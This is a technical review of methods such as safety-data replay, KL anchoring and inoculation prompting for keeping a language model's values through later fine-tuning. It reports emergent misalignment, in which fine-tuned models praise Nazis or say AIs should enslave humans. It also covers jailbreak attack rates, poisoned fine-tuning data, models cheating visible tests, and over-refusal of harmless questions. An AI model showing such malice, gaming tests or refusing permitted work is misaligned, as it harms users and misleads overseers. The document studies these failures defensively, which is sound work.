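# Which added training objectives best preserve a language model's values during later training, and why

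## How later training changes a model's values, and how the change is measured

Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, declines dangerous requests and mostly tells the truth. Training often continues after that, when a company adapts the assistant to its own customers or the developer trains it further on code or mathematics. Downstream training is any training that comes after the developer has instilled the model's values. It can undo good behaviour even when nobody intends it to and the new data looks harmless.

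One way to limit the damage that later training does to a model's values is to add an auxiliary objective, which is a second loss, reward or stream of data used alongside the task's own to protect those values. Comparing such objectives requires some agreement on what the values are, how training damages them and how to detect the damage.

### What counts as a value

Researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's values by examining its internals, so nearly all the evidence comes from what models write and do. This report therefore uses a working definition based on behavior, in which a model's values are its lasting dispositions to behave well, as shown in its refusals, honesty, answers to open questions, and choices in agentic tasks, where it uses tools over many steps. The word "lasting" excludes politeness that comes from a prompt, since an instruction at the start of a conversation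 can make almost any model polite until the conversation ends.

Many studies measure only refusal of harmful requests, because it is easy to measure. Researchers send the model a list of requests that no assistant should fulfil and count the refusals. But refusal is a poor proxy for a model's other values. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) compared models fine-tuned to write insecure code with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, but gave malicious advice in reply to innocent questions. The compliant models fulfilled harmful requests but showed no such malice elsewhere. A test that only counted refusals would have missed the insecure-code models' misalignment.

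### How downstream training works

Supervised fine-tuning pairs prompts with the responses the model ought to give, and adjusts the weights to make each response more probable. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Nothing in the formula refers to behaviour outside the training examples, so a change to the weights that spoils a refusal costs nothing.

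In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. The scorer may be a program that runs tests on code, or a second network trained on human preferences. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

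Either kind of training can update all the weights or only a small add-on. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a rank-16 add-on has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Switching the add-on off restores the original model, which is convenient for methods that compare the trained model with the original.

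### Harmless data wears refusals down

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) made this problem well known. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade each reply for harm from 1 to 5. After Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly did somewhat less damage. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on just ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than 20 US cents, raised the share to 88.8%. A provider can try to filter out harmful examples, but Alpaca had none to filter.

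Later work has found the same thing in newer models, sometimes with much less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained aligned models on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that the models carried out rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, the highest figure among several model families and alignment recipes, while accuracy on a science quiz fell by only about 10%. Random subsets of examples and subsets picked for low conflict with safety did comparable harm. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on mathematics problems alone is enough to weaken refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the finding to models that take speech as input.

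The amount of erosion depends a good deal on the training settings. Qi and colleagues found more of it with larger learning rates and smaller batches. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA and tested it with five jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round refusals. After plain supervised fine-tuning on harmless data, the attacks succeeded only 8.5% to 12.4% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave their models standard questionnaires on the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Agreement with those traits generally rose with the amount of training, which suggests that harmless data can change other things besides refusals.

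### Emergent misalignment

In work released in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. After this training, more than 80% of the code the model wrote for new requests was insecure. In reply to questions unrelated to code, it also began to praise Nazi ideology, suggest hiring a hitman to kill an unwanted husband, and assert that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

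Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training prompt had asked for it, for example for a security class. Because the insecure code was the same in both cases, its content can't easily explain the difference. Betley and colleagues concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters.

Researchers have since found more kinds of training data that cause the effect. These include number sequences heavy with 666 and 911, reckless advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, and, in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), harmless but odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Stronger models seem more prone to the effect. Betley and colleagues report a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and almost none for weaker models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*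 (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The effect also occurs in small open models. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) measured 0.08% misaligned answers in Qwen2.5-7B before training, 4% after insecure code and 20% to 26% after bad legal, medical or security advice.

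These rates depend on how the model is tested and what data it is trained on. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, point out that the misalignment is broad but uneven across test questions, and Betley and colleagues got more of it when they asked for answers in a format close to the training data. The training sets also contain unusually little benign data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that narrow data is an unrealistic proxy for full training and that experimenters should mix in benign data. In one follow-up that Betley and colleagues describe, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. Few customers' datasets contain that much harmful data, so laboratory rates probably overstate how much misalignment ordinary fine-tuning causes.

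### Compassion as a test case

Values also include things a model brings up without being asked. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, studied one of these, compassion for animals. They started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already been trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about the subject, then trained copies of it further. Some copies received supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of either general helpfulness data (Dolly) or programming problems (Magicoder), with identical LoRA settings. Others received GRPO on 1,500 prompts from either helpfulness or coding data.

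The test was ANIMA, a benchmark in which a judge model scores replies for qualities such as moral consideration and harm minimisation. In one question, a landowner asks what to do about several hundred wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model's reply covered fencing, permits and the price per head of culling. The coding-trained model also listed culling, but raised ethical questions about it and suggested fertility control and adoption.

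| Downstream training | ANIMA score, 30 English questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| Supervised, helpfulness data | 35.7% |
| Supervised, coding data | 65.2% |
| GRPO, helpfulness data | 15.4% |
| GRPO, coding data | 30.3% |

The supervised model trained on coding does not differ significantly from the starting model, but the one trained on helpfulness clearly does. The gap between them also appears on non-English questions (48.6% against 22.9%), although all the downstream data was in English. Under GRPO, both models fell well below the starting point, but the two runs used different reward models, so the gap between the resulting models may not come from the data alone.

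The study does not quite show that helpfulness training erases compassion. Dolly is a noisy dataset, and the model trained on it also did badly on ANIMA's control questions (22%, against 56% before training), which suggests some general loss of ability. The study also didn't test a third kind of data, so it can't show whether coding data does unusually little damage or Dolly does unusually much. A second benchmark, on moral reasoning under uncertainty, is best left out of the argument because its English gap was 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in another on the same 67 questions.

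In general, a score for a value also measures the ability to answer questions. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) expected instruction data with no animal content to raise a base model's ANIMA score by making the model better at responding. A related paper, *Teaching AI compassion through synthetic documents*, reports that models trained on compassionate documents kept a significant advantage after 2,500 ordinary instruction examples, but that after 5,000 the gap had narrowed to 52.2% against 51.7%. The narrower gap alone doesn't show whether those models' scores fell or the comparison models' scores rose.

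### Adding an objective

Most auxiliary objectives fit one general form:

total loss = task loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The task loss is the loss that downstream training would minimise without any protection. The auxiliary loss is low while the model keeps the property that its trainers want to protect. The coefficient λ sets how much task performance they will give up for that protection. When λ is zero, training is ordinary fine-tuning, and when it is very high, the model hardly learns the task. Values of λ are hard to compare across methods because different auxiliary losses have different units. Kaczér and colleagues settled on 0.1 for a penalty on changed outputs and 1.0 for a penalty on changed activations, and found that tuning such settings usually improved one measure at the expense of another. When the protection consists of extra data, the share of that data in the training mix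 has the same role as λ.

Five kinds of objective recur in the research. Replay mixes examples of desired behaviour into the later training data. KL anchoring penalises divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of a reference model, a frozen copy saved before the later training began. Representation regularisation penalises or constrains changes in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an output. Self-consistency tasks train the model to agree with its own answers across prompts, contexts or training stages. Identity-reinforcing tasks have the model use what it knows about itself, for instance to recognise its own text.

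Inoculation prompting, an alternative that adds no training objective, asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt so that the model does not learn it as the default. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They attribute this to the prompt making the Spanish unsurprising, which leaves less pressure on the weights to change in general. This explanation fits the earlier observation that training on insecure code does little harm when the user has asked for such code.

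Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, arrived at the same technique independently. They trained a model on examples of cheating, in which the code passed only the visible test, and used prompts that asked for such code. Under normal prompts, the model cheated less than one trained without the request. The method can be brittle. In their sycophancy experiments, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one instruction removed much of the benefit. Tan and colleagues also found that some system prompts could still bring out the broad misalignment after training.

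### What the measures catch and miss

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. For a set H of such requests,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } H \text{ with a reply judged unsafe}}{\text{number of requests in } H}$$

The judge is usually another language model. Percentages from different studies can't be compared directly because the studies measure harmfulness differently. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate includes only replies given the worst of five grades, Guo and colleagues count every reply judged unsafe, and Vennemeyer and colleagues wrap the requests in jailbreaks.

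An auxiliary objective that pushes a model towards refusing can look excellent if attack success rate is the only measure. A model that answers "I can't help with that" to everything has an attack success rate of zero, because it carries out no harmful requests, but it also refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process or roast a chicken. The over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, reveals this problem because it is 100% for such a model.

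Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by asking the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. The coherence condition prevents nonsense from being counted as misaligned. The alignment threshold is low enough that a callous answer rated 35 does not count.

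This score would also miss the model that refuses everything. Under the judge's instructions, printed in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a clear refusal gets the label "REFUSAL" instead of a number, so it can never fall below 30. Rambling also lowers the score, since incoherent answers cannot count as misaligned. This is a practical worry because fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on good code raised its share of incoherent answers from about 1% to nearly 11% in Kaczér and colleagues' tests.

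## Replaying safety data during training

Replay is the most direct way to keep a behaviour through later training, because it continues to train the model on that behaviour. The replayed examples are typically harmful requests paired with refusals. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) presents the advocates' basic argument that if a model's outputs on its earlier data stay the same, its performance should also stay the same on any task that overlaps with that data. A large enough model should have the capacity to learn something new without changing those outputs.

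Replay also makes forgetting easy to notice during training, because the loss on the old examples rises as soon as the model starts to lose the behaviour. *Replay on Demand* (2026) compares the loss on replay text with the original model's loss and replays more when the gap widens. Because replay requires only data, a company can use it even through a commercial fine-tuning service that lets it upload examples but not change the loss function.

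### The replay loss and its gradient

Suppose a share r of the training examples comes from a safety set and the rest from the task. Up to a constant factor, training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{task}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{safe}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

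With 10% safety data, λ is 1/9.

Write g_task and g_safe for the gradients of the two expectations, and η for the learning rate. Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights by −η g_task. For a small step, this changes the loss on the safe answers by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{task}}$$

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the dot product is negative and the loss on safe answers goes up, which means that those answers become less probable. Replay adds λ g_safe to the update, and the change becomes

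$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\left(g_{\text{safe}}\cdot g_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2\right)$$

The squared length of g_safe is never negative, so the extra term always pushes the safe loss down. The term is small at first because an aligned model already gives the safe answers high probability. As task updates weaken the refusals, g_safe grows, and the extra term grows with it until it roughly balances the dot product term. At λ = 1/9, they balance only when the squared length is nine times the size of the negative dot product, so the refusals still weaken a little with this method.

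A stricter variant, A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory), doesn't train on the stored examples at all. It uses them to compute g_safe and, whenever the dot product is negative, subtracts the conflicting part from the task gradient:

$$g_{\text{task}} \leftarrow g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

### From continual learning to safety examples

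Replay comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. The field's central problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task makes a model lose an old skill. A common remedy is to store a small set of examples from the old task and mix them into the new training data.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, did much to establish the same method for safety. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke bad answers, turned them into instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 everyday instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on the mixture. In a check by hand, LLaMA fine-tuned without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples reduced harmfulness substantially,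 with no visible loss on standard benchmarks. The starting models had no safety training to lose, so this did not test preservation, but it showed that a few hundred safety examples could be effective even when mixed with 20,000 others.

### Generating the data when the originals are private

Most developers don't publish their safety data, but replay is easy when they do. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning the fully open Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included some of the model's original post-training data, along with text generated by the unmodified model. For models whose safety data is unpublished, developers who fine-tune them have to rely on generated text alone.

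In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) built a pipeline for this that begins by having the aligned model write harmful requests. They told the model that it had once refused a specific request on some topic and asked it to repeat that request. They also supplied the first words of the reply ("Sure, the specific request is"), and the model filled in the rest. They did this 512 times for each of 38 topics, from terrorism to copyright, which yielded about 19,000 candidates. They then filtered out near-duplicates, off-topic requests, and text that was unusually easy or hard for a small language model to predict.

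Next, the still-aligned model answers each remaining request, and a separate safety classifier checks the answers. Usually fewer than 10% are unsafe. For those, the pipeline asks the model again, adding that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, and keeps the new answer. Finally, the pipeline mixes the safety examples into the task data at a share of 10%, taking half of them from these corrected cases if there are enough. Generating and filtering the data takes about 13 minutes on one H100 chip.

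Fang and colleagues tested the method on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. They compared the method with using no safety data, with using two public safety datasets (Aegis and BeaverTails) and, for OLMo2, with using the original safety data. The figures below are the percentages of replies judged harmful on four safety test sets, averaged over the five tasks.

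| Safety data mixed in | OLMo2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before fine-tuning) | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| Original data | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

Generated data did as well as the original data in the one case where they could be compared. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a point, except for Mistral, which lost about nine points on pronoun resolution and four on medical questions, although its results varied a lot between runs.

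Every model ended up safer than it had been before fine-tuning, which preservation alone can't explain. For Llama 3, the corrected answers account for nearly all of the benefit. Replaying the model's raw answers gave a harmful score of 5.91%, compared with 6.28% with no safety data. Dropping the unsafe answers lowered the score to 4.99%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58%. The method worked here mostly by teaching the model to refuse where it previously hadn't, so the name "generative replay" is slightly misleading. On OLMo2, raw answers did about as well as corrected ones, but that model had very little harm to prevent.

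### Replay against other continual-learning methods

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared replay with older methods from continual learning. They imagined a provider that fine-tunes its model on whatever data a customer uploads. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, on judging the sentiment of film reviews, or on Python code. In a second round, 10% of the customer's data was harmful. Methods that needed stored safety data received an amount equal to 5% of the task data.

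Dark experience replay (DER) did best of the replay methods. It stores harmful prompts together with the aligned model's logits, the raw scores that model gives to each possible next token, and its loss penalises the squared distance between these logits and those of the model being trained. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no examples and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. The version of learning without forgetting (LwF) tested here keeps the model's last hidden states close to the aligned model's on the customer's own data. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

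| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code | Maths, poisoned | Sentiment, poisoned | Code, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Plain mixing | – | – | – | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

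With clean data, the methods that used stored safety examples beat the ones that didn't. DER reduced mathematics accuracy modestly, to 22.0%, compared with 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. A-GEM performed badly with poisoned data, probably because harmful examples and refusals require conflicting updates. The LwF row should be treated with some caution because its attack rates are identical with and without poison on all three tasks, which looks like a copying error. When the harmful share rose to 20%, LwF's attack rate on mathematics jumped to 55.6%, while DER's stayed at 3.5%.

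Plain mixing, the version of replay that most people would use, appears only in the poisoned half of the comparison. It removed most of the damage there, but DER did better, and clearly better on mathematics and code.

### How much data, and which examples

The amount of replayed safety data seems to matter little. When Alssum and colleagues cut the DER buffer from 250 examples to 50, the attack success rate on poisoned mathematics data rose only from 2.3% to 3.5%. More data can even be worse. In Fang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, raising the safety share from 10% to 30% increased harmful replies on one test set from 0.86% to 8.07% after mathematics training. They attribute this to noise in the extra data. Alternatively, the corrected cases may have been the effective examples, and the pipeline may have run short of them, so that they made up a smaller proportion of the larger buffer.

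A model can also memorise a small replay buffer if it is repeated too often. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which replayed ordinary text rather than safety data, this happened with 24 passes over the same buffer, and perplexity on test data (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose from 24.6 to 172. Drawing fresh snippets on each pass fixed this, and a 10% replay share worked better than 30%.

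The choice of examples matters far more. Fang and colleagues removed the answers labelled unsafe from BeaverTails, but adding the rest still left three of their four models much less safe than adding no safety data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently found the same thing in *DataRx*. When they added a random 1% of BeaverTails to seven tasks, the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 rose from 20.2% to 59.2%, whereas a random 1% of Aegis lowered it to 7.5%. Mixing in a public safety dataset without testing it therefore risks making the model less safe.

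To find out what makes an example useful, Zhang and colleagues split harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered, then paired them all with the same one-line refusal as the target. In all three models they tried, training on the prompts the model had answered protected it better than training on those it had refused. The gradient argument predicts this, since an example the model already handles well has a gradient close to zero. Their selection method ranks examples by the gap between the refusal signal in the reference answer and in the model's own answer. With 1% of BeaverTails selected this way, the rate for Llama 3 fell to 13.7%. Spreading the examples over different kinds of harm can also help. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), 150 refusals balanced across categories gave a harm score of 1.19, compared with 1.48 for 150 chosen at random and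 2.37 for none.

### Whose answers to replay

The same argument gives a reason to prefer answers written by the model itself. If the answers are sampled from the model's own distribution, their expected gradient at the start of training is exactly zero, so replay has no effect on average until the model begins to drift. Answers by another writer change the weights from the first step, moving the model towards that writer's style as well as towards safety.

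Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, put this in terms of KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let α be the probability that the original model's answer to a prompt passes a safety filter, and let p⁺ be the distribution of its passing answers. For any distribution q made up only of passing answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p^{+})$$

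The first term is the minimum needed for the model to be safe. The second is the amount added by using answers from another source, and it is zero only when q is the model's own filtered distribution.

These experiments repaired safety in reasoning models after it had been damaged, so they are only indirect evidence about replay. For Qwen3-1.7B, training on self-written data cut harmful replies on the HarmBench test from 52.7% to 28.7%, and average reasoning accuracy barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.4%. With a larger model's answers to the same prompts, harmful replies fell only to 47.3% and reasoning accuracy dropped to 60.9%. But accuracy was 65.0% after training on STAR-1, another set of teacher-written answers, so answers from another model don't always harm reasoning. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports a pattern similar to the first comparison, in which training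 without self-generated data maintained safety scores but reduced nearly all general abilities.

The evidence on safety itself is mixed. When Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 rewrite the reference answers in its own words, its attack success rate fell from 59.2% to 21.5% with BeaverTails but rose from 7.5% to 12.2% with Aegis. Self-written answers may mainly help when the original data is poor.

### Behaviour outside the buffer

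Replay protects behaviour on the examples in the buffer, and protects other behaviour only to the extent that its gradients resemble those of the examples. Critics consider this the method's basic weakness, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it well. Bakman and colleagues fine-tuned four models on sensible advice about keeping and sharing research data, then asked about situations involving people's private data, such as the records of an app's users. The share of misaligned answers rose from at most 2.4% to between 11.9% and 31.2%, depending on the model. Mixing in general safety data did not reliably help, even with 4,000 safety examples to 1,000 task examples. As few as 50 examples about privacy returned the rate to its original level, but, as they acknowledge, choosing those examples requires knowing in advance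 that privacy is at risk.

One response is to let the model propose what goes into the buffer. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) has a model name and describe tasks, then generates examples of each. On tasks outside the buffer, the model lost 3.5% of the answers it had previously got right, compared with 5.0% for random replay, but it gained only half as much on the new task. *Replay on Demand* also found that imperfect stand-in data reduced forgetting compared with no replay. But both results concern accuracy rather than values. The 38 topics in GR-SAP are all harms a model might refuse to help with. None covers whether a model admits a mistake, for example, or considers the horses when a landowner asks about culling them. Nobody has shown that replaying refusals protects values like these.

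### Learning to refuse everything

Replaying a buffer of harmful prompts and refusals can also teach a model to refuse harmless questions. A model that refuses every prompt containing the word "kill" can fit such a buffer perfectly, and training on mathematics problems won't correct it. Bianchi and colleagues' model, trained with 2,000 safety examples, gave overcautious answers to more than half of a set of harmless questions chosen to look dangerous. In Alssum and colleagues' poisoned runs, DER models refused 9% to 16% of such questions, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison omits the aligned model's refusal rate before fine-tuning, so some of this caution may already have been present.

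Fang and colleagues report strong safety scores for GR-SAP but don't measure over-refusal. This omission matters because they count Llama 3's agreement to describe a murder scene for a crime novel as a failure, and correcting that answer means training the model to refuse such requests from novelists.

The usual remedy for over-refusal is to replay harmless requests with helpful answers as well. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that over-refusal nearly doubled in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model when its developers added many more refusals without adding general data. Raising the share of general data from 10% to 50% cut over-refusal from 32.4% to 5.9%, though the test had only 34 prompts, so this was a drop from eleven refusals to two. Safety also began to slip once the share reached 40%. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) settled on 1,200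 examples of each kind. Lee and colleagues included harmless prompts with the model's own answers and kept over-refusal at 2.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, while training the same model on bare refusals raised it to 61.6%. Harmless examples do not always prevent over-refusal, however. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) saw it climb steeply in Mistral even though 30% of their buffer consisted of harmless requests with helpful answers.

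## Penalising drift in the model's outputs

Replay protects the behaviours that someone chose to put in the buffer, whereas KL anchoring appears not to need a list of behaviours to protect. Its penalty grows as the new model's output probabilities move away from those of the frozen reference model, so whatever the old model did becomes the default, including habits that nobody has named. The reference model also supplies the desired answers, so nobody has to write them.

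In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that such a penalty can protect many values at once. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics and on code, then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, power-seeking and acceptance of correction. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the 112 scores by an average of 4.68 percentage points, up or down. Penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 reduced this to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points. The penalty therefore reduced drift across a wide range of unrelated behaviour, even though it was computed only on the mathematics or code used for training. But they trained each setting only once, and the strongest penalty still left about half the drift.

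### The two directions of KL divergence

For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the KL divergence from P to Q is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_z P(z)\,\ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the reference model refuses some harmful request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and that after fine-tuning the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence from the tuned model to the reference model is

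$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31 \text{ nats}$$

and the divergence from the reference model to the tuned model is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23 \text{ nats}$$

The two directions differ because each weights its average by the first distribution. The tuned-to-reference direction averages over the tuned model's outputs, so it gives a large penalty when the tuned model often does something that the reference model almost never did. If the reference model had refused with probability 0.999, the divergence would be 2.09 nats in this direction and 0.50 in the other. The reference-to-tuned direction averages over the reference model's outputs, so it gives a large penalty when the tuned model has mostly stopped doing something the reference model often did. If the reference model added a warning to half of its medical answers and the tuned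 model adds one to only one in a thousand, the divergence is 2.76 nats from reference to tuned but only 0.69 from tuned to reference. Elcock and colleagues used the tuned-to-reference direction, as is usual in reinforcement learning. Most of the other methods below use the reference-to-tuned direction.

Outputs are sequences of tokens, so trainers usually run both models over the same text, compare their next-token probabilities at each position, and average the results.

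The reference-to-tuned direction is closely related to replay. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, split it into two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln p_{\text{ref}}(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[-\ln p_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first term does not depend on the weights being trained. The second is the ordinary training loss on text that the reference model wrote, so minimising this divergence amounts to replaying the model's own answers. Logit distillation on stored prompts, as in dark experience replay, is closely related.

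### Why small changes cost so little

Suppose fine-tuning changes the probability of output i from pᵢ to pᵢ + δᵢ. The changes must sum to zero, so the first-order terms cancel when the logarithm is expanded, leaving

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{p_i}$$

in either direction. The penalty is roughly quadratic, so a change half as large costs a quarter as much. When the refusal probability in the example falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the penalty is about 0.0005 nats. A fall to 0.60 costs more than 400 times as much. The penalty barely resists the first steps away from the reference model, which means that some drift always remains if the task pushes for it.

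The same approximation in terms of the weights is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

where Δθ is the change in the weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the outputs on the anchoring prompts respond to such changes. A change that leaves those outputs alone costs nothing, however much it alters the model's answers to other prompts. This weakens the claim that KL anchoring needs no list of values. Trainers don't have to list the right answers, but by choosing the prompts they still choose which behaviour to protect.

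### Which prompts to anchor on

The easiest option is to apply the penalty to the task's own training data. Mathematics problems include nothing for a model to refuse, so a penalty on that text can protect refusals only indirectly, by limiting changes to weights that refusals also depend on. This protection can still be considerable. When Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, a KL penalty on the same text reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%. When they trained it on insecure code, the penalty reduced the rate from 4.0% to 0.4%. Incoherent answers also became rarer, so a loss of coherence can't explain the improvement.

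The drawback is that the penalty opposes the task directly. In the reference-to-tuned direction, the total loss at each position is lowest when the tuned model's distribution is

$$p_\theta = \frac{p_{\text{data}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{ref}}}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model that best satisfies the objective is an even blend of the old and new behaviour. Bansal and Sanghavi tried the equivalent with sampled text, training on both the dataset's answer and the original model's answer to each prompt. They attribute its poor results to the two answers pushing the model in different directions for the same input.

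A second option is to apply the penalty on a separate set of prompts about values. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) used a reference-to-tuned penalty on 100 harmful prompts. They argue that ordinary training on refusals teaches the model only which token comes next, whereas the reference model's full distribution also shows which alternatives are unsafe and by how much. They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples of a sentiment task, with 5% to 25% of them harmful. The rate of harmful replies stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%, compared with 34.9% to 54.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, while average accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 94.3%. SafeGrad also removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with safety, much as A-GEM does, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

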